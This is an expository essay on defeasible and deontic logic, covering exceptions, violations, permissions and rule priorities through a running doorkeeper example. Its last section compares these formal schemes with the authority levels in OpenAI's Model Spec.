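Let Sup(q) be the set of strict and defeasible rules with the conclusion q, and Att(q) the set of all rules, including defeaters, with the conclusion ∼q. Apart from the condition about strict proofs, the definition is then:

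∃r ∈ Sup(q): r applies, and ∀s ∈ Att(q): s fails, or ∃t ∈ Sup(q): t applies and t > s

The rule t that beats an attacker need not be the rule r that started the argument, so several rules for the same conclusion can together beat all the attackers. Suppose that monotremes and furry animals are typically mammals, whereas animals that lay eggs or have bills typically are not. A platypus has all four properties. If the monotreme rule beats the egg rule and the fur rule beats the bill rule, we can conclude that the platypus is a mammal, even though neither rule beats both attackers.

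An attacker fails only if we can show that one of its conditions is unprovable, and circular rules can make this impossible. The three doors that left default logic without an extension are an example. We can turn each instruction into a defeasible rule for opening a door and a defeater that blocks the rule when the next door is to be open. To prove that the front door is to be open, the doorkeeper must show that he can't prove the same of the side door. To show that, he must prove that the back door is to be open, which requires showing that he can't prove the same of the front door. Because these steps depend on one another in a circle, he reaches no conclusion about any of the doors. This does not affect Ana's case, because her proof doesn't involve the doors.

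### Duties at the door

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) adds obligations and permissions to this logic. If B stands for "the visitor has a badge" and A for "the doorkeeper admits the visitor", the rule B ⇒ₒ A means that the doorkeeper ought to admit a visitor who has a badge. If B is a fact and nothing defeats the rule, OA (A is obligatory) follows. A permissive rule, written with the arrow ⇒ₚ, yields PA (A is permitted) instead. Only an obligation rule can establish OA, but an obligation rule for ¬A, a permissive rule for ¬A or a defeater for ¬A can block it.

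The doorkeeper now has four rules:

- the badge rule, B ⇒ₒ A
- the no-badge rule, ¬B ⇒ₒ ¬A
- the escort rule, E ⇒ₒ A
- the alarm rule, F ⇒ₒ ¬A

He makes the alarm rule superior to the badge rule, and the escort rule superior to the no-badge rule. Somebody has to supply this ordering because the logic doesn't determine it.

On an ordinary morning, the badge rule supports admitting Ana. The no-badge rule does not apply because she has a badge, and the alarm rule does not apply because F is not among the facts. So the doorkeeper ought to admit her (OA). When the alarm rings, the alarm rule applies and no rule beats it, so OA no longer follows. O¬A follows instead, because the alarm rule supports it and beats the badge rule, and the escort rule does not apply.

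In Ben's case, the escort rule beats the no-badge rule, so the doorkeeper ought to admit him. Only the no-badge rule applies to Cy, who must stay out.

When the alarm rings, the rules give the wrong result for Ben. The escort rule supports letting him in, and it beats the no-badge rule but not the alarm rule, so OA doesn't follow. O¬A doesn't follow either, because the doorkeeper ranked the alarm rule only above the badge rule, not above the escort rule. The doorkeeper therefore has no duty to keep Ben out of a burning building unless he also ranks the alarm rule above the escort rule.

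| Visitor | No alarm | Alarm, with the original ranking | Alarm, with the added priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (badge) | OA | O¬A | O¬A |
| Ben (escort only) | OA | neither | O¬A |
| Cy (neither) | O¬A | O¬A | O¬A |

If these four rules were written as normal defaults, Ben's case would have two extensions, whether or not there was an alarm. In defeasible logic, the doorkeeper never has to choose between extensions. If two rules conflict and neither has priority, neither conclusion follows.

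The proof that Ana must stay out during an alarm has to mention the badge rule as one that applied but was defeated. An encoder could start from a record like this to explain the ambulance driver's remaining duties in the park. But the logic has no operator for "would otherwise have been obligatory", so the encoder would have to write those duties as separate rules.

### Suspending an implicature with a defeater

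Suppose the manager has not mentioned escorts and says only, "I am not saying the others must stay out." The doorkeeper can write this as a defeater, ¬B ⇝ A. It applies to both Ben and Cy, and the no-badge rule does not beat it, so O¬A no longer follows for either. OA does not follow either, because a defeater can't establish anything. The doorkeeper therefore has no duty to exclude or to admit them, which is what the manager's remark meant. If the remark were about escorted visitors alone, the defeater would be E ⇝ A.

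Contracts contain similar clauses. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, a defeater removes the duty to pay within seven days for premium customers who place special orders, but it does not oblige them to pay later than that.

However, a defeater attacks a conclusion regardless of which rule supports it. If the alarm rings while Cy is at the door, the alarm rule supports O¬A, but the manager's defeater still applies and the alarm rule is not superior to it. The doorkeeper's duty to keep Cy out therefore disappears, although the manager was only talking about badges. Ranking the alarm rule above the defeater fixes this, but every later rule that excludes people without badges for a reason other than the missing badge will need the same ranking.

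In default logic the doorkeeper avoided the problem by giving the no-badge rule its own atom, R, meaning "this rule is in force". Nute's basic logic allows the same solution. He assumes R by a defeasible rule without conditions, adds R to the conditions of the no-badge rule, and writes the manager's remark as ¬B ⇝ ¬R. He then can't prove R for Cy, so the no-badge rule doesn't apply and the alarm rule is unaffected. The version with obligations and permissions doesn't allow this directly, because the factual conditions of its rules must be facts given at the start, not conclusions of other rules.

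### Does removing a prohibition create a permission?

After the manager's remark, the doorkeeper has no duty to keep Cy out, but this does not obviously mean that he may let Cy in. Governatori and colleagues call an action weakly permitted when the logic shows that the opposite is not obligatory. Letting Cy in and keeping him out are both weakly permitted here, so the doorkeeper breaks no rule either way. A strong permission requires a norm that explicitly permits the action, such as "You may let in escorted visitors".

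A weak permission may exist only because of an oversight in the rules. In another example, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park, another requires them to enter in an emergency, and nobody has ranked the two. In an emergency, entering and staying out are then both weakly permitted. For the same reason, Ben was weakly permitted to enter a burning building.

A permissive rule blocks a prohibition more easily than it creates a permission. Let the manager's permission be E ⇒ₚ A. This rule prevents us from deriving O¬A for Ben unless the no-badge rule is superior to it. But we can derive PA only if the doorkeeper ranks the permissive rule above the no-badge rule. If he leaves the two rules unranked, Ben's admission is neither forbidden nor strongly permitted.

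Defeaters don't normally establish even a permission, but Governatori and colleagues offer two optional definitions under which they do. One counts both permissive rules and defeaters as sources of strong permission, and the other counts only defeaters. They offer these definitions because laws often state exceptions as permissions. For example, when pollution has led to a weekend ban on private cars, someone may still be allowed to drive in an emergency. Under either definition, a defeater yields a permission only if it is superior to the prohibition.

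They consider defeaters and permissive rules very similar, the significant difference being that a permissive rule can list several permissions in order of preference. For someone encoding cancellations, it matters more that "You may let them in" authorises the doorkeeper, while "I am not saying you must keep them out" does not. It seems better to use permissive rules for statements like the first and defeaters for statements like the second, and to leave both optional definitions aside.

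The distinction matters when one norm depends on another. Suppose the doorkeeper must print a pass for anyone he may admit, written PA ⇒ₒ S. In the basic system, only a strong permission triggers this rule. If the manager has only said that she isn't excluding the others, the doorkeeper doesn't print a pass for Cy, which seems right. But he doesn't print one for Ana either, because an obligation to admit her does not entail a strong permission to admit her. Governatori and colleagues suggest that readers who find this too restrictive could let weak permissions trigger such rules as well. Ana would then get her pass, but so would Cy, so it would be safer to add a second printing rule, OA ⇒ₒ S.

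Legal theorists disagree about whether any of this is needed. Alchourrón and Bulygin held that there is only one kind of prescriptive permission, and that "weak" and "strong" merely describe how a permission arises within a system of norms. They may be right about law, but the doorkeeper still has to know whether to print the pass.

### Exceptions and violations

Suppose the doorkeeper doesn't let Ana in on two mornings, although she has her badge. On Monday the alarm is ringing, and on Tuesday he is doing a crossword. Monday is an exception because the duty to admit her does not apply, whereas on Tuesday the duty applies and he violates it. Ana is not admitted on either day (¬A), but the logic gives O¬A on Monday and OA on Tuesday.

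The manager now adds that if the doorkeeper fails to admit somebody he should have admitted, he must ring the visitor's host and apologise (H). Encoding this as (B ∧ ¬A) ⇒ₒ H gives the right result on Tuesday but the wrong one on Monday, when the doorkeeper would have to apologise for keeping Ana out of a burning building. The encoding fails because its condition includes his not admitting her but not whether he had a duty to admit her.

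Governatori and colleagues use the connective ⊗ for such secondary duties, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations. B ⇒ₒ A ⊗ H means that the doorkeeper ought to admit a visitor with a badge and that, if he has this duty and doesn't fulfil it, he ought to ring the host. To derive OH, the duty to ring the host, we must first prove OA, the duty to admit the visitor. On Monday we can't prove OA, so the rule gives him no duty to ring the host.

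The opposite mistake is to treat a violation as an exception. The standard example is a set of cottage regulations discussed by Prakken and Sergot. There should be no fence around a cottage, but if the cottage is next to a cliff, there should be a white fence. If there is a fence, it should be white. An owner has put up a white fence. If his cottage is next to a cliff, he has done what he should. Otherwise he has broken the first rule, and by painting the fence white he has only done the best he can after breaking it.

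Both rules about white fences apply in narrower circumstances than the rule against fences. If we let every narrower rule override a broader one, the owner could escape the ban on fences by building a fence. In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, van der Torre and Tan (2013) formalise the principle that a breach counts as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the broken one. They want criminals to have as few opportunities as possible to excuse their behaviour as exceptional. The cliff cancels the duty not to have a fence, but the fence only overshadows that duty, which remains in force, so the owner still has to pay the penalty.

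In their account, the duty not to have a fence disappears completely next to a cliff. They contrast this with a promise someone must break to prevent a disaster, which is still a duty, though not the one to act on. The cottage owner by the cliff is therefore more like the patriots with their truck, and the promise-breaker more like the ambulance driver.

The connective ⊗ also affects whether somebody has complied overall. Governatori and colleagues describe a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. She pays late, with 10% interest. If the contract states these duties as three separate rules, she has violated two of them. If it joins them with ⊗ in one rule, she has complied, although to a lower degree than if she had paid on time. They consider the second verdict legally correct.

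This is plausible for late invoices, where the interest is more or less the price of paying late. It is less plausible for another of their examples, a 2009 Australian law that forbids engaging in credit activities without a licence and sets a penalty of 2,000 civil penalty units. They encode the penalty as the next link in the chain and the licence as a permission that overrides the prohibition. The permission correctly makes a licensed lender an exception. But an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty would count as having complied with the Act, to a lower degree, and a regulator would surely say he had broken it. An encoder needs to know whether the law sets a price for some conduct or punishes it, and this may not be clear from the text alone.

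### Ranking worlds twice

Many logics of conditional obligation rank possible worlds from better to worse, and have no rules for defeating other rules. They count O(q/p), "if p, then q ought to be the case", as true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. This works well for violations, because it can compare bad worlds with worse ones, but it has trouble with exceptions. For example, suppose visitors without badges ought to stay out, but visitors without badges who have an escort ought to come in. Then none of the best worlds with a visitor who has no badge can contain an escort, so visitors without badges ought not to have escorts.

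Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception and takes the objection from John Horty. In Horty's own example, we ought not to eat with our fingers, but we ought to eat asparagus with them, and so, absurdly, we ought not to be served asparagus.

Parent ranks worlds twice, by how normal they are and by how good they are. One world is at least as good as another if every obligation violated in the first is also violated in the second. An obligation does not count as violated where a more specific obligation overrides it. One obligation can override another only if the two conflict, its condition is strictly narrower, and the more general obligation can still be fulfilled under that narrower condition. "If you kill, kill gently" doesn't override "Do not kill", because someone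 who kills cannot fulfil the general obligation.

O(q/p) is true if there is a world among the most normal ones with p and q such that no world among the most normal ones with p and ¬q is at least as good. When judging what ought to happen, one assumes that things are as normal as p allows.

The doorkeeper has to rewrite his rules for this system, because having an escort is not a special case of having no badge:

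- O(A/B) and O(¬A/¬B)
- O(A/¬B ∧ E), which overrides O(¬A/¬B)
- O(¬A/B ∧ F), which overrides O(A/B)
- O(¬A/¬B ∧ E ∧ F), which overrides O(A/¬B ∧ E)

He also states that visitors normally have no escort and that the alarm normally isn't ringing. The results for Ana, Ben and Cy then match the last column of the table when the alarm is ringing, and are the same as before when it isn't. On an ordinary morning, letting Ben in violates no rule, because the escort rule overrides the no-badge rule, but keeping him out violates the escort rule. It no longer follows that visitors without badges ought not to have escorts, since a world in which an escorted visitor comes in is as good as any other.

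The statements about normality are needed to preserve the general duty. The world in which Ben comes in with his escort violates nothing, so it is as good as any world in which visitors without badges stay out. Without the statements about normality, that world would falsify the claim that these visitors ought to stay out, and the doorkeeper would lose a general duty merely because it has an exception. Parent calls this the drowning effect.

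The set of violated obligations is empty on Monday, when the alarm keeps Ana out, and contains O(A/B) on Tuesday. The system thus separates exceptions from violations by definition, whereas someone encoding norms as defeasible rules has to separate them by ranking the rules and arranging chains of duties correctly.

Parent's semantics also gives the right answer about Dee, who has either a badge or an escort. O(A/B ∨ E) is true because, among the most normal worlds, letting her in breaks no obligation and keeping her out always breaks one. In defeasible logic, facts are single statements or their negations, so the doorkeeper can't write down what he knows about her.

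The two approaches also differ when nobody has settled a conflict. If the doorkeeper uses his original escort rule, O(A/E), neither it nor the no-badge rule overrides the other. In Parent's semantics, he ought to let Ben in and also ought to keep him out, though nothing absurd follows. Defeasible logic gives him neither duty. Neither result helps the doorkeeper, but the manager might prefer Parent's because two opposite duties are easier to notice than a missing one.

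Defeasible logic can also miss a conflict, because it compares only rules whose conclusions negate each other. Piazza and Sabatini formalise the dilemma of Plato's Euthyphro as two obligations, to prosecute one's father for murder and not to dishonour him, together with the fact that prosecuting him dishonours him. Defeasible logic would derive both obligations without detecting the conflict. Parent takes such background facts into account when testing whether obligations conflict.

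However, Parent's system can settle conflicts only by specificity. If the head of security outranks the manager, the doorkeeper cannot express this in the system, and he has to build every exception into the conditions of a new obligation. Parent leaves priorities to future work, along with permissions that act as exceptions. The manager's "I am not saying the others must stay out" also has no obvious encoding, since it imposes no obligation that could override the old one.

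### Norms as constraints on a program

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, translate norms into answer set programming, a style of programming in which one describes a problem and the computer looks for the sets of statements that solve it. These answer sets serve as possible worlds. An obligation becomes a constraint that excludes every world in which it isn't met. In this notation the doorkeeper's rules could be:

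```
:- badge, not admit, not alarm.
:- -badge, not -admit, not escort.
:- escort, not admit, not alarm.
:- alarm, not -admit.
```

Each line lists things that must not occur together. A minus sign means that a statement is false, and "not" means that the program cannot establish it. The first line therefore excludes worlds in which the visitor has a badge, the program can't establish that he comes in, and it can't establish that an alarm is ringing. If we leave open whether the doorkeeper admits the visitor, the program finds exactly one acceptable world for each visitor, whether or not an alarm is ringing. These worlds agree with the corrected table.

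The program's main advantage over defeasible rules is that it produces complete courses of action that satisfy all the norms together. It can also restrict combinations. If Ana and Ben are on opposite sides of a lawsuit, one more line of code can exclude every world in which both are in the lobby. A defeasible rule has a single conclusion about a single act, so the doorkeeper would have to decide in advance which of them to turn away.

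Violations are harder to handle. On Tuesday the facts are that Ana has a badge and the doorkeeper hasn't admitted her. The first line excludes every such world, so the program has no solution. Gupta and colleagues drop an obligation once it has been violated, much as they do when an exception overrides it. In this example, we add "not -admit" to the first line, so that the constraint no longer applies once the program includes the fact that Ana hasn't been admitted.

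The program then has a solution for Tuesday, but the solution doesn't show that the doorkeeper did anything wrong. Parent writes that Prakken and Sergot raised this problem in 1996 about earlier systems in which an obligation vanishes when somebody violates it. If we can no longer infer that there should be no fence, we can't say that the fence's owner has broken a rule. Similarly, a constraint that makes the doorkeeper ring Ana's host whenever Ana has a badge and stays outside will also apply on Monday, unless the encoder repeats the exception for alarms in that constraint.

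Dropping obligations once they are violated also weakens them before anyone violates them. Gupta and colleagues discuss Roderick Chisholm's puzzle, in which Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he doesn't. When Gupta and colleagues leave open whether he goes, the program accepts two worlds, one in which he goes and tells them and one in which he does neither. This avoids the contradiction that the puzzle causes in standard deontic logic. But the program ranks neither world above the other, so staying at home is as acceptable as going. In Governatori and colleagues' system, Jones would still have a duty to go if he stayed at home, and he would also have a duty not to tell his neighbours he was coming.

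An encoder can partly avoid this problem by naming the circumstances in which a constraint lapses. In Gupta and colleagues' example of a borrowed car, if the car is wrecked, the program derives that the borrower fails to return it. Separate names for excuses and breaches would let the encoder tell Monday from Tuesday, but the method does not require them, and the program accepts both worlds whatever names the encoder uses.

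The treatment of permissions is worse. Gupta and colleagues translate "p is permitted" into a constraint that excludes worlds in which p is definitely false, leaving only those in which p is true or undecided. If a host says "You may take tea" and the guest declines, no acceptable world remains.

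## Priorities: deciding which rule gives way

In defeasible logic, Ana stays out of a burning building only because the doorkeeper ranked the alarm rule above the badge rule. The logic applies his ranking but does not justify it. Lawyers traditionally use three principles to rank conflicting rules. The more specific rule prevails over the more general one (*lex specialis*), the later over the earlier (*lex posterior*), and the rule from a higher authority over one from a lower authority (*lex superior*).

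These principles often agree, but they can also give three different answers about one visitor. Suppose the doorkeeper receives these instructions in the same week:

- Monday, from the head of security, who outranks the manager: "Turn away anyone who comes after six."
- Tuesday, from the manager: "Let in couriers who come after six."
- Wednesday, from the manager: "Send anyone who comes after six to the porter at the back door."

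A courier arrives at seven on Wednesday evening. If the rule from the highest authority takes priority, the doorkeeper turns him away. If the most specific rule takes priority, the doorkeeper lets him in, and if the latest instruction does, the doorkeeper sends him round the back.

Legal principles can settle some of these conflicts. On the usual view, a later general rule does not displace an earlier specific one, so Tuesday's instruction beats Wednesday's. A subordinate cannot overrule her superior, so Monday's instruction, from the head of security, beats both, and the doorkeeper turns the courier away. But the head of security may have let the manager make exceptions for deliveries. In that case the manager acted within her authority on Tuesday, and the doorkeeper can't tell this from rank alone.

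An encoder can often tell which rule is more specific from the formulas alone, since every courier who comes after six is somebody who comes after six. To apply the other two principles, the encoder has to record who gave each instruction and when, because a formula such as B → A contains neither.

None of the three principles quite explains why Ben gets in. The escort rule beats the no-badge rule because the manager stated the escort rule and only implied the no-badge rule. She also added the escort rule later, but the order doesn't matter here. If she had said "Admit escorted visitors" first and "Admit visitors who have a badge" second, the doorkeeper would have inferred the no-badge rule from the later instruction, and Ben should still get in. For instructions, then, we need a fourth principle, that what a speaker says outranks what she implies. This principle is easy to apply when one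 person gives all the instructions, but harder when a superior implies one thing and a subordinate says another.

### Rules about which rule prevails

Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, lists specificity, reliability and authority as sources of priority, and adds our own reasoning. His version of default logic, which he sets out at length in the book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), has room for all of them. He starts with fixed priorities. A theory consists of facts, defaults and an ordering of the defaults, and the reasoner guesses a set of defaults to act on, which Horty calls a scenario. A default is binding in a scenario if it meets three conditions:

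1. It is triggered, which means that its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the defaults in the scenario.
2. It is not conflicted, which means that the negation of its conclusion does not follow from them.
3. It is not defeated, which means that no stronger triggered default has a conclusion incompatible with its own.

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. A stable scenario yields an extension unless one of its defaults rests only on its own conclusion, as "if A, then A" does.

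Let m be Monday's instruction and t Tuesday's, and let m > t mean that m prevails over t. If the doorkeeper fixes m > t in advance, the courier's only stable scenario is {m}. The scenario {t} is not stable because m is triggered and stronger, so m defeats t.

With variable priorities, the doorkeeper can derive m > t instead of fixing it. Horty lets statements such as m > t appear among the facts and as conclusions of defaults. He adds to the facts that the ordering is transitive and that two defaults can't each prevail over the other. To test a scenario, the reasoner works out which priorities follow from it and then checks whether the scenario is stable under those priorities. The doorkeeper could add three defaults:

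- a: m > t, because the head of security outranks the manager
- s: t > m, because Tuesday's instruction is more specific
- g: a > s, because authority matters more than specificity

The only stable scenario is {m, a, g}, and the courier stays out. The scenario {t, s, g} is not stable because g ranks s below a, so a defeats s.

If the doorkeeper learns that the head of security has left deliveries to the manager, he can add a default that lets him conclude s > a from this fact, and rank that default above g. The courier then comes in, although the doorkeeper has changed no rule about visitors. This is the main advantage of variable priorities, because who may overrule whom often depends on the circumstances.

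Someone can ask why authority should matter more than specificity, and the doorkeeper can answer with another default. He has to stop adding defaults at some point, but the logic does not determine where.

### Outranking a rule and switching it off

The manager's remark "I am not saying the others must stay out" cancels a rule without supplying a stronger one. Horty represents this with the predicate Out. If Out(δ) follows from a scenario, the default δ is not triggered there, even if its premise holds. The manager's remark becomes Out(no-badge rule). This formula serves the same purpose as the atom R in Reiter's logic, but the encoder doesn't have to put it into the rule in advance.

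Giving a disregarded rule a very low priority cannot replace Out. Horty once proposed something similar, with a threshold below which defaults no longer count, but putting a rule below the threshold also excludes every weaker rule. Suppose a Captain orders a soldier to do something, a Major orders him not to, and a Colonel tells him to ignore the Major. The soldier should now obey the Captain. If the Colonel's order had put the Major's order below the threshold, it would have excluded the Captain's weaker order as well.

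Sometimes excluding a reason should exclude weaker reasons too. In another of Horty's examples, one mathematician claims to have proved a conjecture and a more reliable one claims to have refuted it. A third, more reliable than both, then says that the second is too unreliable to trust. We should not then rely on the first, who is even less reliable. Horty therefore leaves the choice to the encoder, who can add that excluding a default also excludes every weaker one.

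Under Horty's definitions, a lower-ranked rule can switch off a higher-ranked one. If the Captain tells the soldier to ignore the Major, who outranks him, the Captain's order takes effect. The Major's order could defeat it only if their conclusions were contradictory, and "Do as I say" does not contradict "Ignore the Major". Horty tentatively suggests rewording the Major's order as "Do this, and do not treat this order as excluded". The two orders then contradict each other, and the Major's prevails.

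### The order puzzle

Even a complete ranking may not determine what to do. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, quote a puzzle of Horty's in which Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three officers:

- The Captain, who dislikes the cold, orders that the heat should be on during the winter.
- The Major, who wants to save energy, orders that the window should not be opened during the winter.
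- The Colonel, who dislikes being too warm and doesn't care about energy, orders that the window should be opened whenever the heat is on.

It is winter. The Colonel outranks the Major, who outranks the Captain, so O'Reilly knows how every pair of orders ranks.

The simplest procedure, which Liao and colleagues call Greedy, is to keep carrying out the highest-ranking order that currently applies and doesn't contradict the orders already carried out. At first the heat is off, so the Colonel's order does not apply. The Major's is the highest that does, so O'Reilly keeps the window shut. Then he turns on the heat for the Captain. Now the Colonel's order applies, but it contradicts the Major's, so O'Reilly ignores it. He has obeyed the two lower officers and disobeyed the highest, which is an odd result for a method based on rank.

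Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter's method avoids this by starting from a guess about the outcome. O'Reilly treats every order whose condition holds in the guess as unconditional, applies these orders from the highest rank down, and checks whether the result matches the guess. Suppose he guesses that the heat is on and the window is open. All three conditions hold, so he opens the window for the Colonel, skips the Major's order and turns on the heat for the Captain, which matches the guess. If he guesses that the heat is on and the window is shut, the same conditions hold and he again ends up with an open window, so the guess fails. Horty's stable scenarios give the same answer.

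James Delgrande and Torsten Schaub take a ranking to mean that the reasoner must deal with higher rules before lower ones. O'Reilly can end up with the heat on and the window open only by applying the Captain's order before the Colonel's, because the Captain's order makes the Colonel's applicable. He can end up with the window shut only by letting the Major's order block the Colonel's higher-ranked order. Neither outcome respects the ranking, so there is no extension.

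Hansen's procedure, as Liao and colleagues describe it, first selects the orders that O'Reilly can obey together, starting with the highest-ranking officer's. He can obey both the Colonel and the Major if the heat is off. He can't add the Captain's order without breaking one of theirs, so he drops it. This leaves him with an order to keep the window shut and no order about the heat.

| Method | Heat | Window | Order that gives way |
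|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | on | shut | the Colonel's |
| Brewka and Eiter | on | open | the Major's |
| Hansen, in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives* | no order | shut | the Captain's |
| Delgrande and Schaub | no extension | no extension | none |

Liao and colleagues trace the difference between the first two rows to two ways of ranking a chain of reasoning. The argument for opening the window uses the Captain's order and then the Colonel's, while the argument for keeping it shut uses only the Major's. If a chain is ranked by its last link, the Colonel's order is compared with the Major's and the window is open. If it is ranked by its weakest link, the Captain's order is compared with the Major's and the window stays shut. They prove that these correspondences hold whenever the ranking is complete. Nute's defeasible logic compares only the rules that directly support opposite conclusions,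 so it gives the last-link result.

Hansen thinks the earlier approaches leave the puzzle unresolved, and his own answer has some merit. With the heat off and the window shut, the Colonel is not too warm and the Major is saving energy, so only the Captain, the lowest-ranking officer, has a complaint. But nobody has ordered O'Reilly to leave the heat off. If he may ignore the Captain whenever obeying would trigger an awkward order from above, many of the Captain's orders will lapse without anyone countermanding them. I expect most sergeants would side with Brewka and Eiter, though I would be less confident if the Colonel had also said that he couldn't stand open windows.

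The Colonel may also have implied that the heat should be off if the window is closed. Liao and colleagues mention this possible objection but leave such pragmatic considerations out of their formalism. The implied order would be equivalent to the original if that were a classical conditional, but for a rule that works only forwards it is a new order, and it changes the results. If we add it just below the Colonel's original order, the Greedy procedure shuts the window and then turns the heat off. Brewka and Eiter's method now gives two extensions, one with the heat on and the window open, the other with the heat off and the window shut. The outcome therefore depends on whether the encoder wrote down what the Colonel implied, even though the ranking of the officers is unchanged.

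A ranking can also leave the more popular methods without an answer. In an example adapted from one of Horty's theories, the Captain orders Corporal O'Reilly to turn on the heat, and the Colonel, who outranks the Captain, orders him to turn it off whenever it is on. If O'Reilly turns it on, the Colonel's order defeats the Captain's, but without the Captain's order, the Colonel's no longer applies, so no scenario is stable. A sensible corporal would leave the heat off, but none of the scenarios supports that.

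### Catala and the fixed tree of exceptions

Anyone who calculates taxes has to settle these questions. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for statutes based on a heavily restricted form of prioritized default logic. Its main example is Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which lets people who sell their main home leave the profit out of their taxable income. The general rule comes first, but applying it correctly requires reading the later paragraphs. One caps the amount at $250,000, the next raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples, and another withdraws the whole benefit from anyone who used it for a different sale in the previous two years.

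Catala turns each such definition into a default term:

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩

Here e₁ to eₙ are exceptions, j is the condition of the general rule and c is its result. The program evaluates the term as follows:

1. It evaluates all the exceptions.
2. If two or more of them yield a value, it stops with a conflict error.
3. If exactly one yields a value, that value is the result, and the program looks at neither j nor c.
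4. If none yields a value and j is true, the result is c.
5. If none yields a value and j is false, the result is empty.

An exception is itself a default term, so it can have exceptions of its own. An empty result inside a larger term simply means that the exception does not apply, whereas a conflict error stops the whole program. With J for the conditions on married couples, the cap becomes

⟨ ⟨ | J :- $500,000⟩ | true :- $250,000⟩

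For a couple who meet the conditions, the inner term yields $500,000 and the program returns it. For anyone else, the inner term is empty, so the program falls back on $250,000.

The doorkeeper's first instruction and the fire alarm look like this:

⟨ ⟨ ⟨ | F :- no⟩ | B :- yes⟩ | true :- no⟩

On an ordinary morning the innermost term is empty, so Ana's badge gives "yes". During an alarm the innermost term gives "no", which becomes the result. Cy has no badge, so he gets the outermost "no". The doorkeeper doesn't have to write that "no" himself, because Merigoux and colleagues treat every yes-or-no condition as false unless some rule makes it true, which they say is how the law works. The language thus supplies the implicature about badges automatically, and would do so even if the manager had left before finishing her instructions.

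Suppose the doorkeeper adds the escort rule as another exception to the outermost "no":

⟨ ⟨ ⟨ | F :- no⟩ | B :- yes⟩, ⟨ | E :- yes⟩ | true :- no⟩

Ben now gets in. But if a visitor has both a badge and an escort, the program stops because two exceptions apply, even though both give "yes". It also stops if the alarm rings while Ben is at the door, because one exception gives "no" and the other "yes". Stopping is inconvenient, but safer than what defeasible logic did in the same situation, which was to reach no conclusion and give no warning. Catala's error message shows where the conflicting definitions are. The doorkeeper can then merge the two rules into one with the condition B ∨ E and make the alarm an exception to it.

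The first version of Merigoux and colleagues' design followed the original presentation of prioritized default logic. Each term also carried an ordering, which the program consulted while running to decide between exceptions. They found this version nearly impossible to explain. Its evaluation rules were complicated, and it made proving that the compiler preserves a program's meaning very challenging. They also found the ordering unnecessary, because every American or French statute they examined stated a general case and then its exceptions, so the text already fixed the priorities. In the final version, the programmer states which definition each exception overrides, and these links form a tree for each quantity the program calculates.

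The fixed tree rules out Horty's variable priorities. The program cannot use the fact that the head of security has delegated deliveries to derive that Tuesday's instruction prevails, so the programmer has to write the delegation into the conditions of the exceptions or rearrange the tree. The programmer also cannot state a general rule that later rules beat earlier ones and have Catala derive the priorities from it. Someone has already applied *lex specialis* or *lex superior* when a rule is placed in the tree, and the tree doesn't record which principle they used.

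Because each tree covers only one quantity, Catala cannot rank an order about the heat against an order about the window. This helps in O'Reilly's case. The Captain's order is the only one about the heat, so the heat is on. The Colonel's order is an exception to the Major's, so the window is open, as it is under Brewka and Eiter's method. If the Colonel orders O'Reilly to turn off the heat whenever it is on, the definition of "heat" depends on itself and the compiler rejects it. It would reject the three circular instructions about doors for the same reason.

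As in Reiter's logic, the result does not show that an overridden rule would otherwise have applied. This hardly matters for a tax cap, but it would matter for the ambulance in the park.

### Authority levels written in prose

Companies that run language models also need to rank instructions, and they do it in English. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, adds levels of authority to its general goals because OpenAI considers the goals too broad to settle complex cases in which they conflict. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, links to a version dated 18 December 2025 and lists the levels as root, system, developer and user. Developers build products on OpenAI's models, and users talk to those products. Guidelines rank below the user level, and quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default.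 An earlier version, discussed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, had a single platform level at the top.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy in the Model Spec and every instruction the model receives has a level of authority. Policies at the root and system levels are hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the hard rule prevails. Most other policies are defaults. The default against being abusive, for example, has less authority than a user's request, so a user who asks for a roast should generally get one.

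Some defaults are easier to override than others. A user-level default holds until a developer or user explicitly asks for something else. Context or what the model knows about the user can also override a guideline implicitly. In the Model Spec's example, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. The user hasn't mentioned swearing, but pirates swear, so the request overrides the guideline against it.

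This resembles Grice's distinction between explicit and contextual cancellation. It also shows that the guideline level is more than the lowest rank. A formal priority relation orders rules already written down. It would place the pirate's request above the guideline, but the two conflict only once somebody has inferred that the user wants swearing. Such an inference, however plausible, isn't enough to override a user-level default. The level therefore determines what counts as a competing instruction as well as which instruction prevails.

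The Model Spec also ranks instructions by source, whereas the priorities in defeasible logic and Catala hold between individual rules. An encoder who adds a rule to a defeasible theory has to compare it with every rule it might contradict. Ranking by source takes much less work, because a new message to a model gets its level from its sender, and the later of two messages at the same level prevails. But a user can't make an exception to a developer's broad rule just by giving a more specific instruction, unless the developer has left room for it, and the model has to judge whether the developer has.

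OpenAI tells the model to put the "letter and spirit" of higher instructions first, and the spirit presumably includes much of what they imply. Suppose a developer builds an assistant for visitors to an office building and writes, "Give the door code to visitors who have a badge number." A user writes, "I have no badge number, but give me the code anyway." The developer's instruction implies that this user shouldn't get the code, but doesn't literally forbid it. If priorities applied only to the literal rules, there would be no conflict, and the assistant would hand over the code. If the spirit counts, the developer's implicature outranks the user's explicit request, and the assistant refuses. So what is said outranks what is implied when both come from the same speaker, but not always when the speakers differ in rank.

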